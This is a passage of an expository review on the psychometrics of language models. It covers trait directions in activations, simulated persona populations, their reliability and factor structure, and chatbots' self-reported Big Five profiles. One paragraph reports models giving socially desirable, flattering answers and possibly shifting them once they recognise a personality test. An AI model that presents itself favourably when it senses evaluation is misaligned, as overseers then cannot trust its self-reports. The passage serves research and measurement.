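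Geng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the human and model tables, which cover 73,920 pairs of 385 scales. In 10,000 shuffles, the correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.004 and none came near 0.77, so luck is not a serious explanation. Some of the agreement comes from near-synonyms, which any model of English would place together. When they removed pairs within clusters of scales that people treat as almost interchangeable, the correlation fell to 0.71.

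The character names are a more serious complication, because Geng and colleagues chose them using people's ratings. For each end of each scale, they took the five characters rated most extreme. The 3,850 places were filled by 877 characters, so each was used more than four times on average. If people rate cunning characters as ruthless too, the same villains will tend to represent both traits, which will partly explain why the two directions come out similar. Some of the correlations in the human ratings may therefore have been carried into the model's results by the choice of characters. Geng and colleagues also ran the procedure with only the trait word in the prompt. On the 220 scales that worked under every prompt, the correlation between the human and model tables was 0.635 without names and 0.775 with both name and trait. The names may also have helped by producing more vivid behaviour,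 but 0.635 is the safer estimate of how closely the model's own associations between traits match people's.

Two axes accounted for most of the variance in the model's directions. The larger, with 37%, ran from ignorant, lazy and vague to knowledgeable, diligent and precise, and Geng and colleagues interpret it as competence. The other, with 22%, was warmth, which separated friendly, forgiving traits from cold, vengeful ones. No other axis reached 10%. In 1968, researchers studying human impressions found very similar axes when they analysed which trait words people judged alike. These two axes are broader than the Big Five. The model's agreement with people doesn't depend only on the competence axis, since the correlation was still 0.61 after Geng and colleagues removed that axis from every direction.

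They also fed the model quoted dialogue from 256 characters it had not played and compared its activations with the 385 directions. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. One of the failures was Little John, whose blunt lines produced a cold, self-interested profile, although people rate him a warm companion. The directions seem to pick up how a character talks, which is often a good guide to personality but sometimes misleads.

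These findings all come from one model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. Geng and colleagues expect other systems to learn the same axes, but they haven't tested this. They also haven't shown that the model uses this arrangement of traits when it writes.

### From 20 answers to nine other questionnaires

Fictional characters have whatever combinations of traits their writers gave them. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used answers from 816 real people in China, who had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine others on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and coping. The researchers gave seven language models, five of them tested in two modes, one person's 20 answers at a time and asked them to fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person.

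Liu and colleagues mainly measured how closely the correlations between questionnaires in the simulated data matched those in the real data, rather than how closely each person's scores matched. If people who report frequent mood swings also report more stress, for example, the simulated people should show the same link. The human correlations accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the models' correlations.

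A model might do this just by matching questions with similar meanings, such as one about mood swings and one about anxiety. To check, Liu and colleagues built a simpler predictor from a program that scores how closely two sentences are related. It predicted each answer as a sum of the person's 20 Big Five answers, weighted by the similarity scores. This predictor reached 52%. Matching meanings therefore explains a good part of the pattern, but the language models did much better.

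The models also exaggerated the correlations between traits. In Gemini 2.5 the correlations were about 1.4 times as strong as in people, so a human correlation of 0.3 became roughly 0.43. Liu and colleagues think this happens because the models leave out the random error that arises when people misread questions or get bored. When they added noise to a model's predictions, the exaggeration shrank, but missing noise probably isn't the whole explanation. The reliability of the scales averaged 0.87 in the simulated data and 0.75 in the human data. By the standard formula, that difference would strengthen a typical correlation between two scales by a factor of only 0.87/0.75, or 1.16. Another likely cause is that each simulated person consists of only 20 answers. A real person's stress also depends on her job and her health, which weakens its correlation with her personality.

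The gap between 88% and 52% also depends on how good the simpler predictor was. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* describes SurveyBot3000, a language model further trained to predict correlations from the wording of questionnaires alone. On new questions, its estimates agreed with human data at 0.59 for pairs of questions and 0.84 for pairs of scales. If these figures are ordinary correlations, 0.84 corresponds to about 71% of the variation. The comparison is rough, because the questionnaires were different and the extra training may have taught the model more than the meanings of words. Still, it suggests that wording contains more of the pattern than Liu and colleagues' simple predictor could extract.

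Similar results exist for human values. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The study recovered much the same arrangement of values from the embeddings of a standard survey's questions as psychologists find in people's answers. This method has trouble with opposites, because "I like risk" and "I avoid risk" are about the same subject and so tend to get similar embeddings. The study introduced a correction that produced the missing negative correlations without extra training.

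In a 2026 experiment, GPT-4 wrote questionnaires and predicted how people would answer before anyone had seen the questions. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, its accuracy was 0.71 for a questionnaire based on a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for one based on astrology. IT Edge News' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses, study finds* adds that GPT-4 correctly predicted correlations between questions in both. Astrology has not succeeded in explaining personality, so a questionnaire can evidently produce predictable answers without being based on a sound theory of personality.

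### Whether ratings describe people or words

In the 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade raised a similar worry about human raters. Under their systematic distortion hypothesis, people who rate someone from memory fill in what they have forgotten with traits similar in meaning to those they remember. A counsellor who remembers that a boy was loud would also rate him as talkative, whether or not he talked much. The correlations between traits would then largely reflect the raters' language. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but doubted that these differences are organised into broad traits.

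They based this on studies that compared three measures: how often behaviours occurred together when observers recorded them on the spot, how strongly the same behaviours correlated in later ratings from memory, and how similar the names of the behaviours were in meaning. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise seven such studies. The pattern in the memory ratings correlated at 0.75 with similarity of meaning but only at about 0.25 with the pattern in the records. In Theodore Newcomb's 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp, loud expressions of delight or disapproval hardly correlated with talking a lot at the table in the observers' records (0.08), but the correlation in their later ratings was 0.92. The observers also agreed almost as well about behaviours that at most one of them had seen as about behaviours that many had seen.

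Several psychologists replied that the records were at fault. Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne objected in 1979 that counting simple acts is a poor way to measure complex psychological concepts. Romer and Revelle identified a specific problem. Observers usually gave each event the single label that fitted best. If a woman says "You might try the other road", an observer who writes down "suggests" will not also write down "advises", so two behaviours that are nearly the same never appear together. In one of Shweder and D'Andrade's own studies, advising and suggesting had a correlation of zero in the records and 0.51 in the memory ratings. It is hard to believe the zero. (The observers in that study could use several labels at once, but Romer and Revelle suspect that they rarely did.)

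Romer and Revelle tested whether memory adds structure to trait ratings. Eight psychology students read 32 short descriptions of eight imaginary men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose the best of eight trait labels for each description, while the other four rated each description on all eight traits. Afterwards, everyone rated the men from memory. Among the students who chose single labels, the pattern of which traits went together in their immediate judgments correlated at only 0.45 with the pattern in their memory ratings, much as Shweder and D'Andrade would predict. Among those who rated every trait, the correlation was 0.91, and the traits' similarity in meaning matched the immediate pattern (0.71) at least as closely as the memory pattern (0.63), suggesting that memory did not add the structure.

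The experiment answers the claim about memory better than the worry about words. It couldn't show which behaviours go together in life, because the descriptions already contained trait adjectives and Romer and Revelle had constructed each man to display one trait consistently. They argue that meaning legitimately shapes how people describe an action from the start, because an action has no label until someone gives it one. That is fair for "advises" and "suggests", but for "talkative" and "cheerful" we want to know whether the same people really are both.

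Semin and Greenslade's *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* takes a position between the two sides. It distinguishes verbs for behaviours from adjectives for traits, and proposes that similarity of meaning distorts ratings on the adjectives but not the verbs. This matters for research on language models, which relies heavily on trait adjectives.

There is also reason to expect word meanings to reflect which traits actually go together. If people who smile at strangers are usually also willing to help them, speakers will find it useful to have one word, "friendly", that covers both. Ratings could then match word meanings because the words follow people's behaviour. The lexical hypothesis would predict something like this, but it doesn't rule out stereotypes, which language can preserve just as easily.

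Because of this dispute, a model's match with human ratings can't show whether it has learned how people behave. Geng and colleagues compared against remembered impressions of invented people, whose behaviour was only imagined by writers. Liu and colleagues used real people, but compared questionnaire answers with other questionnaire answers. In both cases, a model could succeed by learning how people talk about personality, including any mistakes they share.

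A better test would be to ask models to predict correlations between recorded behaviours, especially where word meanings suggest a different answer. For the boys at the camp, a model could predict a correlation near 0.9, as in the ratings, or near 0.1, as in the records. This test would need better records than Newcomb's. Romer and Revelle describe an ideal method in which each observer watches for only one behaviour and scores it continuously, so that recording one behaviour can't rule out recording another, and observers' beliefs about which behaviours go together can't link them in the data.

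Even a perfect result from Geng and colleagues' method would show only what a model has learned about people, not how it usually behaves. The method requires the model to act out both ends of every scale, and the direction from cold to warm is the same whether the model is usually cold or usually warm. In their data, 54 of the scales had one end that was morally worse than the other. When the prompt contained only the trait word, the model produced fewer than ten clear examples of the bad end on 18 of these scales. When the prompt added the name of a suitable character, it produced enough for all 54. The model could portray a cruel or dishonest person, but often didn't do so unless the prompt named a character to play.

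## Whether populations of prompted personas show the human trait pattern

Researchers can prompt a language model to play a thousand characters with different personalities and treat them as a sample of people. The sample simulates a human population only if the characters' traits vary as much as people's do and correlate in the same way.

The method is simple:

1. Researchers collect many short persona descriptions.
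2. They put one description in front of a questionnaire item, such as "I am the life of the party", and ask the model to rate the item as that person.
3. They repeat this for every item and every persona. The result is a table with a row for each persona and a column for each item, just as a survey of people would produce.
4. They analyse the table as if it came from people, looking at which items rise and fall together across the personas.

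### Eighteen models and 50 short biographies

The strongest positive evidence comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues' *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. All are now old, and the newest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

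Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 personas, each made up of a few everyday facts with no mention of trait levels. One describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The researchers combined each persona with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent rated 419 items: a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 short scales for mood, aggression, values and creativity. The model received each item separately, without its earlier answers. The researchers recorded the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability.

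They first checked reliability, mainly with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items of one scale vary together. For a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM post-trained to follow instructions, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the base model of the same size, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

They then compared the two Big Five questionnaires. Extraversion on one should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other (convergent validity) and much less with, say, agreeableness on the other (discriminant validity). Serapio-García and colleagues report the average correlation for matching traits and its average distance from the correlations for non-matching traits. Subtracting one from the other gives the typical size of the non-matching correlations:

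| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits, two questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The results in the first column are impressive for every model except the base model, but those in the second are less impressive. People's Big Five scores correlate only weakly with one another, while the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo's personas correlated strongly across all five traits. Only five of the 18 models reached the distance of 0.40 that the researchers had set as their standard for distinguishing traits.

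The 11 other scales mostly correlated with the personality traits as they do in people, at least in the larger post-trained models. The prompts did not specify these correlations. Extraverted personas reported more positive moods, and agreeable ones reported less aggression. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity.

The researchers also tried to set the traits directly. They took 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added words like "a bit" or "extremely" to produce nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models, the requested level correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.80 or more on average. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores rose by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest requested levels. Setting all five traits at once was harder, particularly for small models.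 When Flan-PaLM 8B was asked for extreme levels of all five traits, its typical agreeableness score was 2.88 when the requested level was extremely low and only 3.52 when it was extremely high.

As a check on the questionnaire scores, the largest model in each of four families wrote social media updates for the same personas, and a separate program estimated personality from the text. The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

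These are good results, but the number of respondents is misleading. If the 25 wordings affected the answers, a persona's answers to different questionnaires shared an influence unrelated to its personality. If they didn't, the 1,250 respondents were close to 50 personas copied 25 times. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition makes the data unsuitable for ordinary factor analysis, but they ran one "with great caution" on the 13 models whose data allowed it. Over 72% of the 300 items loaded on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

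### High reliability without five factors

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) mainly tested factor structure in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They had the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a newer, 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 briefly described personas. In people, its items form five fairly clean groups, and reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction to the others. None of the models reproduced the five groups, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items.

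A hundred respondents are few for 60 items, so some blurring would be likely with people too. Sühr and colleagues therefore also measured how well a model with five fixed factors fitted the answers, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual standard. GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best, GPT-3.5 0.36 and Llama 2 0.32. People answering a different Big Five questionnaire also fell short of the standard, at 0.71. GPT-4 came much closer to their score than the other two language models did.

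They also tested whether the models agreed with opposite items when the prompt contained no persona. On a 50-item questionnaire, they scored the ordinary and reverse-keyed items separately and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is zero for a consistent respondent and 2 for someone who answers 4 to everything. Among about a million people, the average difference was close to zero. It was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was 0.6, which was higher than for 89% of people but not statistically unusual.

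The personas' answers were nevertheless reliable. Alpha averaged 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2 when earlier answers stayed in view, compared with 0.87 for people. A questionnaire can be this reliable without measuring five traits. Alpha follows approximately the same formula as the reliability of a person's weekly average, with items in place of moments. If all 60 items correlated at 0.4 with one another, whatever trait they belonged to, each 12-item scale would have an alpha of 12 × 0.4 / (1 + 11 × 0.4), or 0.89. But any two of the five scales would also correlate at 0.89, so the questionnaire would measure one thing five times. Alpha can't reveal this because it is calculated separately for each scale.

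Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, found signs of the same problem. This is one of the main negative results, and Serapio-García also worked on the best-known positive one. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 44-item Big Five Inventory and eight other scales, using two sorts of persona. Of the personas, 150 were short biographies of the kind described above, and another 1,000 consisted mostly of demographic facts, such as age, occupation, income and number of children, taken from real participants in a large British survey.

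With the short biographies, reliability was acceptable on nearly every scale, and GPT-4's traits mostly correlated in sensible ways with mood, aggression and creativity. But the Big Five correlated with one another much more strongly than in people. For four traits, GPT-4's item loadings were comparable to those of people, but nearly all its neuroticism items loaded below 0.40. With the demographic personas, only three or four of the 13 scales reached a reliability of 0.70. The five-factor analysis of GPT-4's answers failed, most likely because the factors overlapped too much to separate.

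### Why the results differ

Questionnaire length accounts for part of the disagreement about reliability. The 300-item questionnaire has 60 items for each trait, and the one that Sühr and colleagues used has 12. If items correlate at only 0.1, a 60-item scale has an alpha of 0.87, while a 12-item scale has 0.57. Sühr and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with the possibility that PaLM simulated people better than their three models.

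How the answers are collected also matters. Serapio-García and colleagues scored the possible answers, so every item produced a rating. Sühr and colleagues limited the model to a single token (a word or piece of a word) and entered a 3, the middle of the scale, when that token wasn't a valid answer. Petrov and colleagues noticed that answers beginning with a digit were overwhelmingly 3s, so they let the models write freely and took the first digit that appeared. Many 3s unrelated to the persona weaken any structure in the other answers.

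But the studies probably differ most in what the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 appears in all three. Its reliability was good in the first and acceptable in the other two, and its scores didn't separate the traits well in any study that checked. The reliability figures alone make the studies seem to conflict more than they do.

Results from newer models are closer to the human pattern but not conclusive. Across 11 models, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 for the Big Five scales under personas, about the same as in people, although the scores barely predicted the models' behaviour. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examined factor structure in four recent models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus, that simulated particular people. It treated questionnaire items as a network, looked for groups of closely linked items,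 and repeated the search on random resamples of the data. "Is talkative" and its opposite, "is reserved", fell into the same group in every resample for all four models, and items for the other traits were almost as stable. The older models' trouble with reverse-keyed items is therefore not a permanent limitation. But correct grouping is a weaker result than human-like loadings, because items can fall into the right five groups even when those groups are much too strongly correlated.

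*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) used simulated agents to recreate the research behind HEXACO, a six-factor rival to the Big Five. It used trait adjectives instead of questionnaire statements. When the study extracted five factors, it named them introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and provincialism. The first two look like parts of human extraversion, and none of the five is neuroticism. The five factors together explained only 19.5% of the variance. The answers still had a structure, though not the Big Five, because the adjectives within each factor were related in meaning. For example, "deceptive", "manipulative" and "sly" all loaded at about 0.88 on dishonesty.

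### When the prompt contains the answer

When a prompt states a trait level, the answers may only repeat the instruction. How serious this circularity is depends on what the prompts contained.

This objection is weak against the links that Serapio-García and colleagues found with their everyday biographies, because a liking for ravioli doesn't state a trait level, though Petrov and colleagues point out that such biographies do contain hints about how someone thinks and behaves. The objection is much stronger against the experiment with social media updates, where the same prompt stated the trait level and produced both the questionnaire score and the text. The requested level correlated with the text at about 0.77, averaged over traits and models. Suppose it correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.85. Then the score and text would correlate at 0.77 × 0.85, or 0.65, even if they had nothing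 in common except the instruction, and that is close to the observed correlation of 0.67.

This calculation is rough, since it mixes two kinds of correlation and the 0.85 is an assumption, but it leaves little for an underlying personality to explain. The comparison with people's 0.38 also favors the models, because the prompts spread the personas evenly from one extreme of a trait to the other, whereas most people are near the middle, where differences are harder to detect. The experiment does show that the models applied an instruction consistently to two quite different tasks, which is useful for anyone who wants to control a chatbot's style.

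The traits that a prompt leaves out are more informative. If the model has learned the human pattern, raising one trait should move the others slightly, in the directions seen in people. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the unmentioned traits mostly stayed put. In one version of PaLM, typical openness remained near 3.00 while the prompts pushed each of the other traits from one extreme to the other. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more. The researchers rightly treated this stability as a sign of precise control, but the model would simulate people better if the unmentioned traits had shifted a little, by the amounts seen in people.

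*Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* reports a study in which GPT-4 received real people's Big Five scores and answered a personality questionnaire as those people. Its scores matched theirs very closely, as one would expect, but its answers were more consistent than theirs and its factors were more sharply separated. Petrov and colleagues instead found a less clear structure than in humans. Both results make sense if the model largely works from what the prompt contains. Five separate scores would lead to five separate factors, while a vague biography would make the model infer all five traits from the same few hints.

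Questionnaire items can also reveal what they measure. "I see myself as someone who is talkative" nearly names its trait, so a model can answer items about the same trait alike just by recognising the trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tested this by reducing the cues to what the items measured. The models' answers to items meant to measure the same thing then became less consistent. Post-training had strengthened the pattern of answers on a standard values questionnaire, but not on the reworded items. Some of the structure in simulated answers therefore probably comes from the questionnaire's wording and would disappear with subtler questions.

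### Interviews instead of trait levels

One way to avoid the circularity is to give the model material from a real person's life and have it infer the traits. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people in the United States for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer surveys as that person. On a long-running national survey of social attitudes, the simulated people matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

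Comparing the simulation with people's own consistency is sensible, because nobody can predict the part of a person's answers that she would change if asked again. Interviews also contain combinations of traits that no researcher chose, so if talkative interviewees are also cheerful in the simulation, that link may come from the interviewees themselves. But an interview can include direct statements such as "I've always been shy", so some overlap between prompt and questionnaire can remain. A simulation could also predict most individual answers correctly and still make traits too strongly correlated across the population, if its errors all lean towards what is typical of each sort of person.

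### Four dark traits that became one

Personality researchers distinguish several unpleasant traits. Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate others coldly for gain, narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance, psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness, and sadism is enjoyment of others' pain. These traits correlate in people, which makes them a harder test than the Big Five. A model that only separates nice people from nasty ones will reproduce the broad pattern but miss the differences between these traits.

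Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues published such a test in *Ethics & Behavior* in 2026. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, an essay in the newsletter Beautiful Minds, describes the results. Its author is a psychologist who helped develop a questionnaire used in the study. The researchers compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. They instructed the models to be, for example, highly Machiavellian or deeply humane, then gave them moral dilemmas. Their scoring method separates three influences on a moral choice: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing.

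People with stronger dark traits were less sensitive to norms, and people with stronger light traits, such as faith in humanity, were generally more sensitive. The models reproduced the direction of both relationships. But their dark characters showed almost no sensitivity to norms, which isn't true of real people. Responses were also essentially the same across the four dark traits, and across the light traits, even though the researchers had supplied detailed background on how the traits differ.

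The near-zero scores are partly a product of the design. The prompts asked for strong versions of each trait, while an ordinary sample contains few strongly Machiavellian people, so some exaggeration is unsurprising. The merging of the traits is harder to explain this way. The prompt named the trait and explained what made it distinct. This circularity should have helped the models, but the distinctions still didn't appear in their choices.

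An earlier study of the same kind was more favourable. In *When AI “possesses” personality*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 4,832 responses from GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 with those of 370 people. They concluded that the models could simulate different levels of good and evil traits and that these levels changed the models' moral judgments. This doesn't contradict the later result, because simulating more or less evil characters requires only one dimension, while distinguishing a narcissist from a sadist requires at least two.

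### Why simulated people are too alike

Simulated populations tend to vary too little, and this would be true even of a model with perfect knowledge of people. The variance of any answer in a human population has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{Var}\big(E[X \mid d]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(X \mid d)\big]$$

Here X is the answer and d is the description in the prompt. The first part is the variance between the average answers of people with different descriptions. The second is the variance among people who share a description. For example, two 40-year-old accountants with two children and the same income can differ greatly in how much they enjoy parties. If a model always gives the average answer for a description, the second part is zero. If demographic facts explain 10% of the human variance in extraversion, the simulated population would have only that 10%, and a standard deviation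 about a third of the human one, even if the model's average for every description were correct. The studies by Serapio-García, Sühr and Petrov and their colleagues mostly recorded the most likely answer rather than the average, but the effect is similar.

The same process inflates correlations between traits. If the description gave only a person's age, and the model's answers became steadily more agreeable and more conscientious with age, the two traits would correlate perfectly among the simulated people. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities would restore some variance. But when each item goes to the model separately, the samples are independent, so a persona can describe itself as the life of the party on one item and as silent on the next. The added variance is therefore noise rather than consistent differences between personas.

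Petrov and colleagues' demographic personas fit this account. Their answers clustered around 2 and 4, on the socially desirable side of each trait. The researchers also compared each simulated person with the real participant who had the same demographic profile, and GPT-4's trait scores were off by an average of 0.62 points. Guessing the average for everyone would be off by only 0.56 points if human scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is plausible on a five-point scale. The errors were largest for the people least like a pleasant assistant, those who were less agreeable, less conscientious, less extraverted, less open and more neurotic.

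*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) measured the losses in a much newer set of 37 models. It used questionnaires on work engagement, work performance and attitudes to change rather than the Big Five, and compared the models with 263 Lithuanian employees whose profiles served as personas. The models reproduced the directions of effects well. Changing a persona from non-manager to manager, or the reverse, shifted the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44.

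Simulated employees' answers varied less from item to item than real employees' answers did. The standard deviation of a typical respondent's answers across items was 0.79 for the simulated employees and 1.19 for the real ones, so the simulated variance was about 44% of the human variance. Given one real and one simulated questionnaire, a simple classifier could tell which was which about 99% of the time. For 10 of the 37 models, the factor loadings on the engagement questionnaire matched the human ones no more closely than could happen with the items shuffled.

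Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also asked whether a language model was needed. They built a statistical simulation, a Gaussian copula, which copies how often people give each answer and how strongly the answers correlate, and draws new respondents at random. On a combined score for similarity to the human data, the copula reached 0.82 and the best language model 0.81, while the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. The comparison slightly favors the copula, because it had been fitted to other employees' answers to the same questionnaires. But the gap remained both when the researchers showed the models examples of real people's answers and when they told the models to avoid their usual biases.

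The distortions have practical consequences for research that uses simulated people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on simulated employees, and it predicted outcomes for real employees less accurately than guessing the average would have. The simulated data also contained significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the real employees showed none.

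## What questionnaires show about differences between models

A researcher can also give the questionnaire to a model without assigning it a persona. The answers then describe the assistant character, and each model counts as one respondent. Many users feel that chatbots differ in character. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) likens Claude to an overly thoughtful colleague and calls Grok, xAI's chatbot, direct and contrarian. If models differ from one another as people do, scores should vary between models, and the same traits should correlate as in people.

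### Stable and flattering self-descriptions

Sophie Körner and colleagues at the University of Mainz gave self-report questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism to 70 people and seven language models, and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, though Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?* lists Gemini 2.5 among them. The article also reports that each model took the tests ten times and tended to produce much the same profile each time. On average, the models scored higher than the people on agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism.

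Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* reports that when the researchers repeated the test a day later, the Big Five scores correlated at 0.88 with the earlier ones, similar to the usual figure for people. But according to Nautilus, only one chatbot took the test again. If so, the 0.88 would show only that one model's high scores stayed high and its low scores stayed low, whereas an ordinary retest correlation shows whether many respondents keep their rank. A day's wait also makes little difference to a model with unchanged weights and no memory of the first test.

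The models and the people also wrote short descriptions of themselves, and ten people and six models rated the writers' personalities. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that the models differed more clearly in their questionnaire answers than in these ratings. The favourable impression from the questionnaires carried over to the texts. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil* reports that human raters judged the chatbots more positively than the people on all five traits, above all on emotional stability.

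Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave each of five chatbots the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2, 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, in a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026. Digital Trends reports that the chatbots gave stable, favourable self-descriptions and that their scores shifted with the language. On open-mindedness, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 in English and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83, but both scored 4.81 in Mandarin. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism in Mandarin than in English. No chatbot's scores fully matched those of people from the country whose language it was using.

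UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* describes earlier work by Jacopo Amidei and colleagues (2025) that found similar shifts. The cause of these shifts is unclear. The Chinese study couldn't separate the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design and the translation of the items. A translated item may measure something slightly different from the original, which is again the problem of measurement invariance.

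*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives an idea of how large the differences between models are. It put the 44-item Big Five Inventory to three OpenAI models, 20 times each, and set the averages beside those of a human sample:

| Trait | People, average | People, standard deviation | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 | 0.66 | 4.69 | 4.68 | 4.58 |
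| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 0.73 | 4.69 | 4.12 | 4.06 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | 0.90 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.78 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 0.72 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.24 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

The human standard deviation shows how much one person differed from another, so it is the right yardstick for the gaps between models. Repeated runs of a single model varied less, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.39. On agreeableness the three models were within 0.03 points of each other, or about 4% of a human standard deviation. On conscientiousness and extraversion the gaps were much larger, at 0.86 and 0.76 of a standard deviation. The models differ noticeably on some traits, then, but hardly at all on others, and on agreeableness and neuroticism all three sit well to the favourable side of the human average. (Three successive products of one company are not much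 of a population, of course.)

Older results are mixed on how much models differ. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) called the Big Five profiles of six English-language models "surprisingly homogeneous". *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) found significant differences between six models on four of the five traits. These findings are compatible because, if a model hardly varies from run to run, a modest number of runs will make even a trivial difference statistically significant. A study described in Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* also tested seven models at two points in time and found Llama 3 and GPT-4o more consistent than GPT-4 and Gemini.

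Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports it in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2, and says that it was stronger in newer and larger models. Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder?* shows one chatbot's profile becoming less neurotic and more agreeable after 20 questions. Salecha and his team suspect that by then the chatbot's input made it apparent that this was a personality test. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that the chatbot's earlier answers remain in its input, and a model that has already described itself as kind and calm will tend to keep doing so.

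### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Repeatable scores and significant differences don't yet show that models differ in personality. A model that answers 4 to every item today will do the same tomorrow, and it will differ very significantly from a model that answers 2 to every item. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff, uses a simple formula to separate such habits from traits. It treats respondent i's answer to item j as

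$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, which is 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" on a neuroticism scale, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, such as "I keep my cool". The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans towards the high end of the answer scale whatever the item says, and negative for one who leans towards the low end. The term ε covers everything else that affects the answer.

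For a forward item, the two midpoints cancel and the answer is θ + b + ε. For a reverse item, it is 2m − θ + b + ε. Over many items ε roughly averages out, so a respondent's two averages are

$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait enters the two averages with opposite signs, and the bias enters both with the same sign. Suppose that respondents differ only in how neurotic they are. The more neurotic ones agree more with the worry items and less with the calm items, so across respondents the averages correlate at −1. Now suppose that they differ only in bias. Those who lean towards the high end score high on both kinds of item, and the correlation is +1. When respondents differ in both ways, independently, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Dividing by the variance of either average gives the correlation:

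$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

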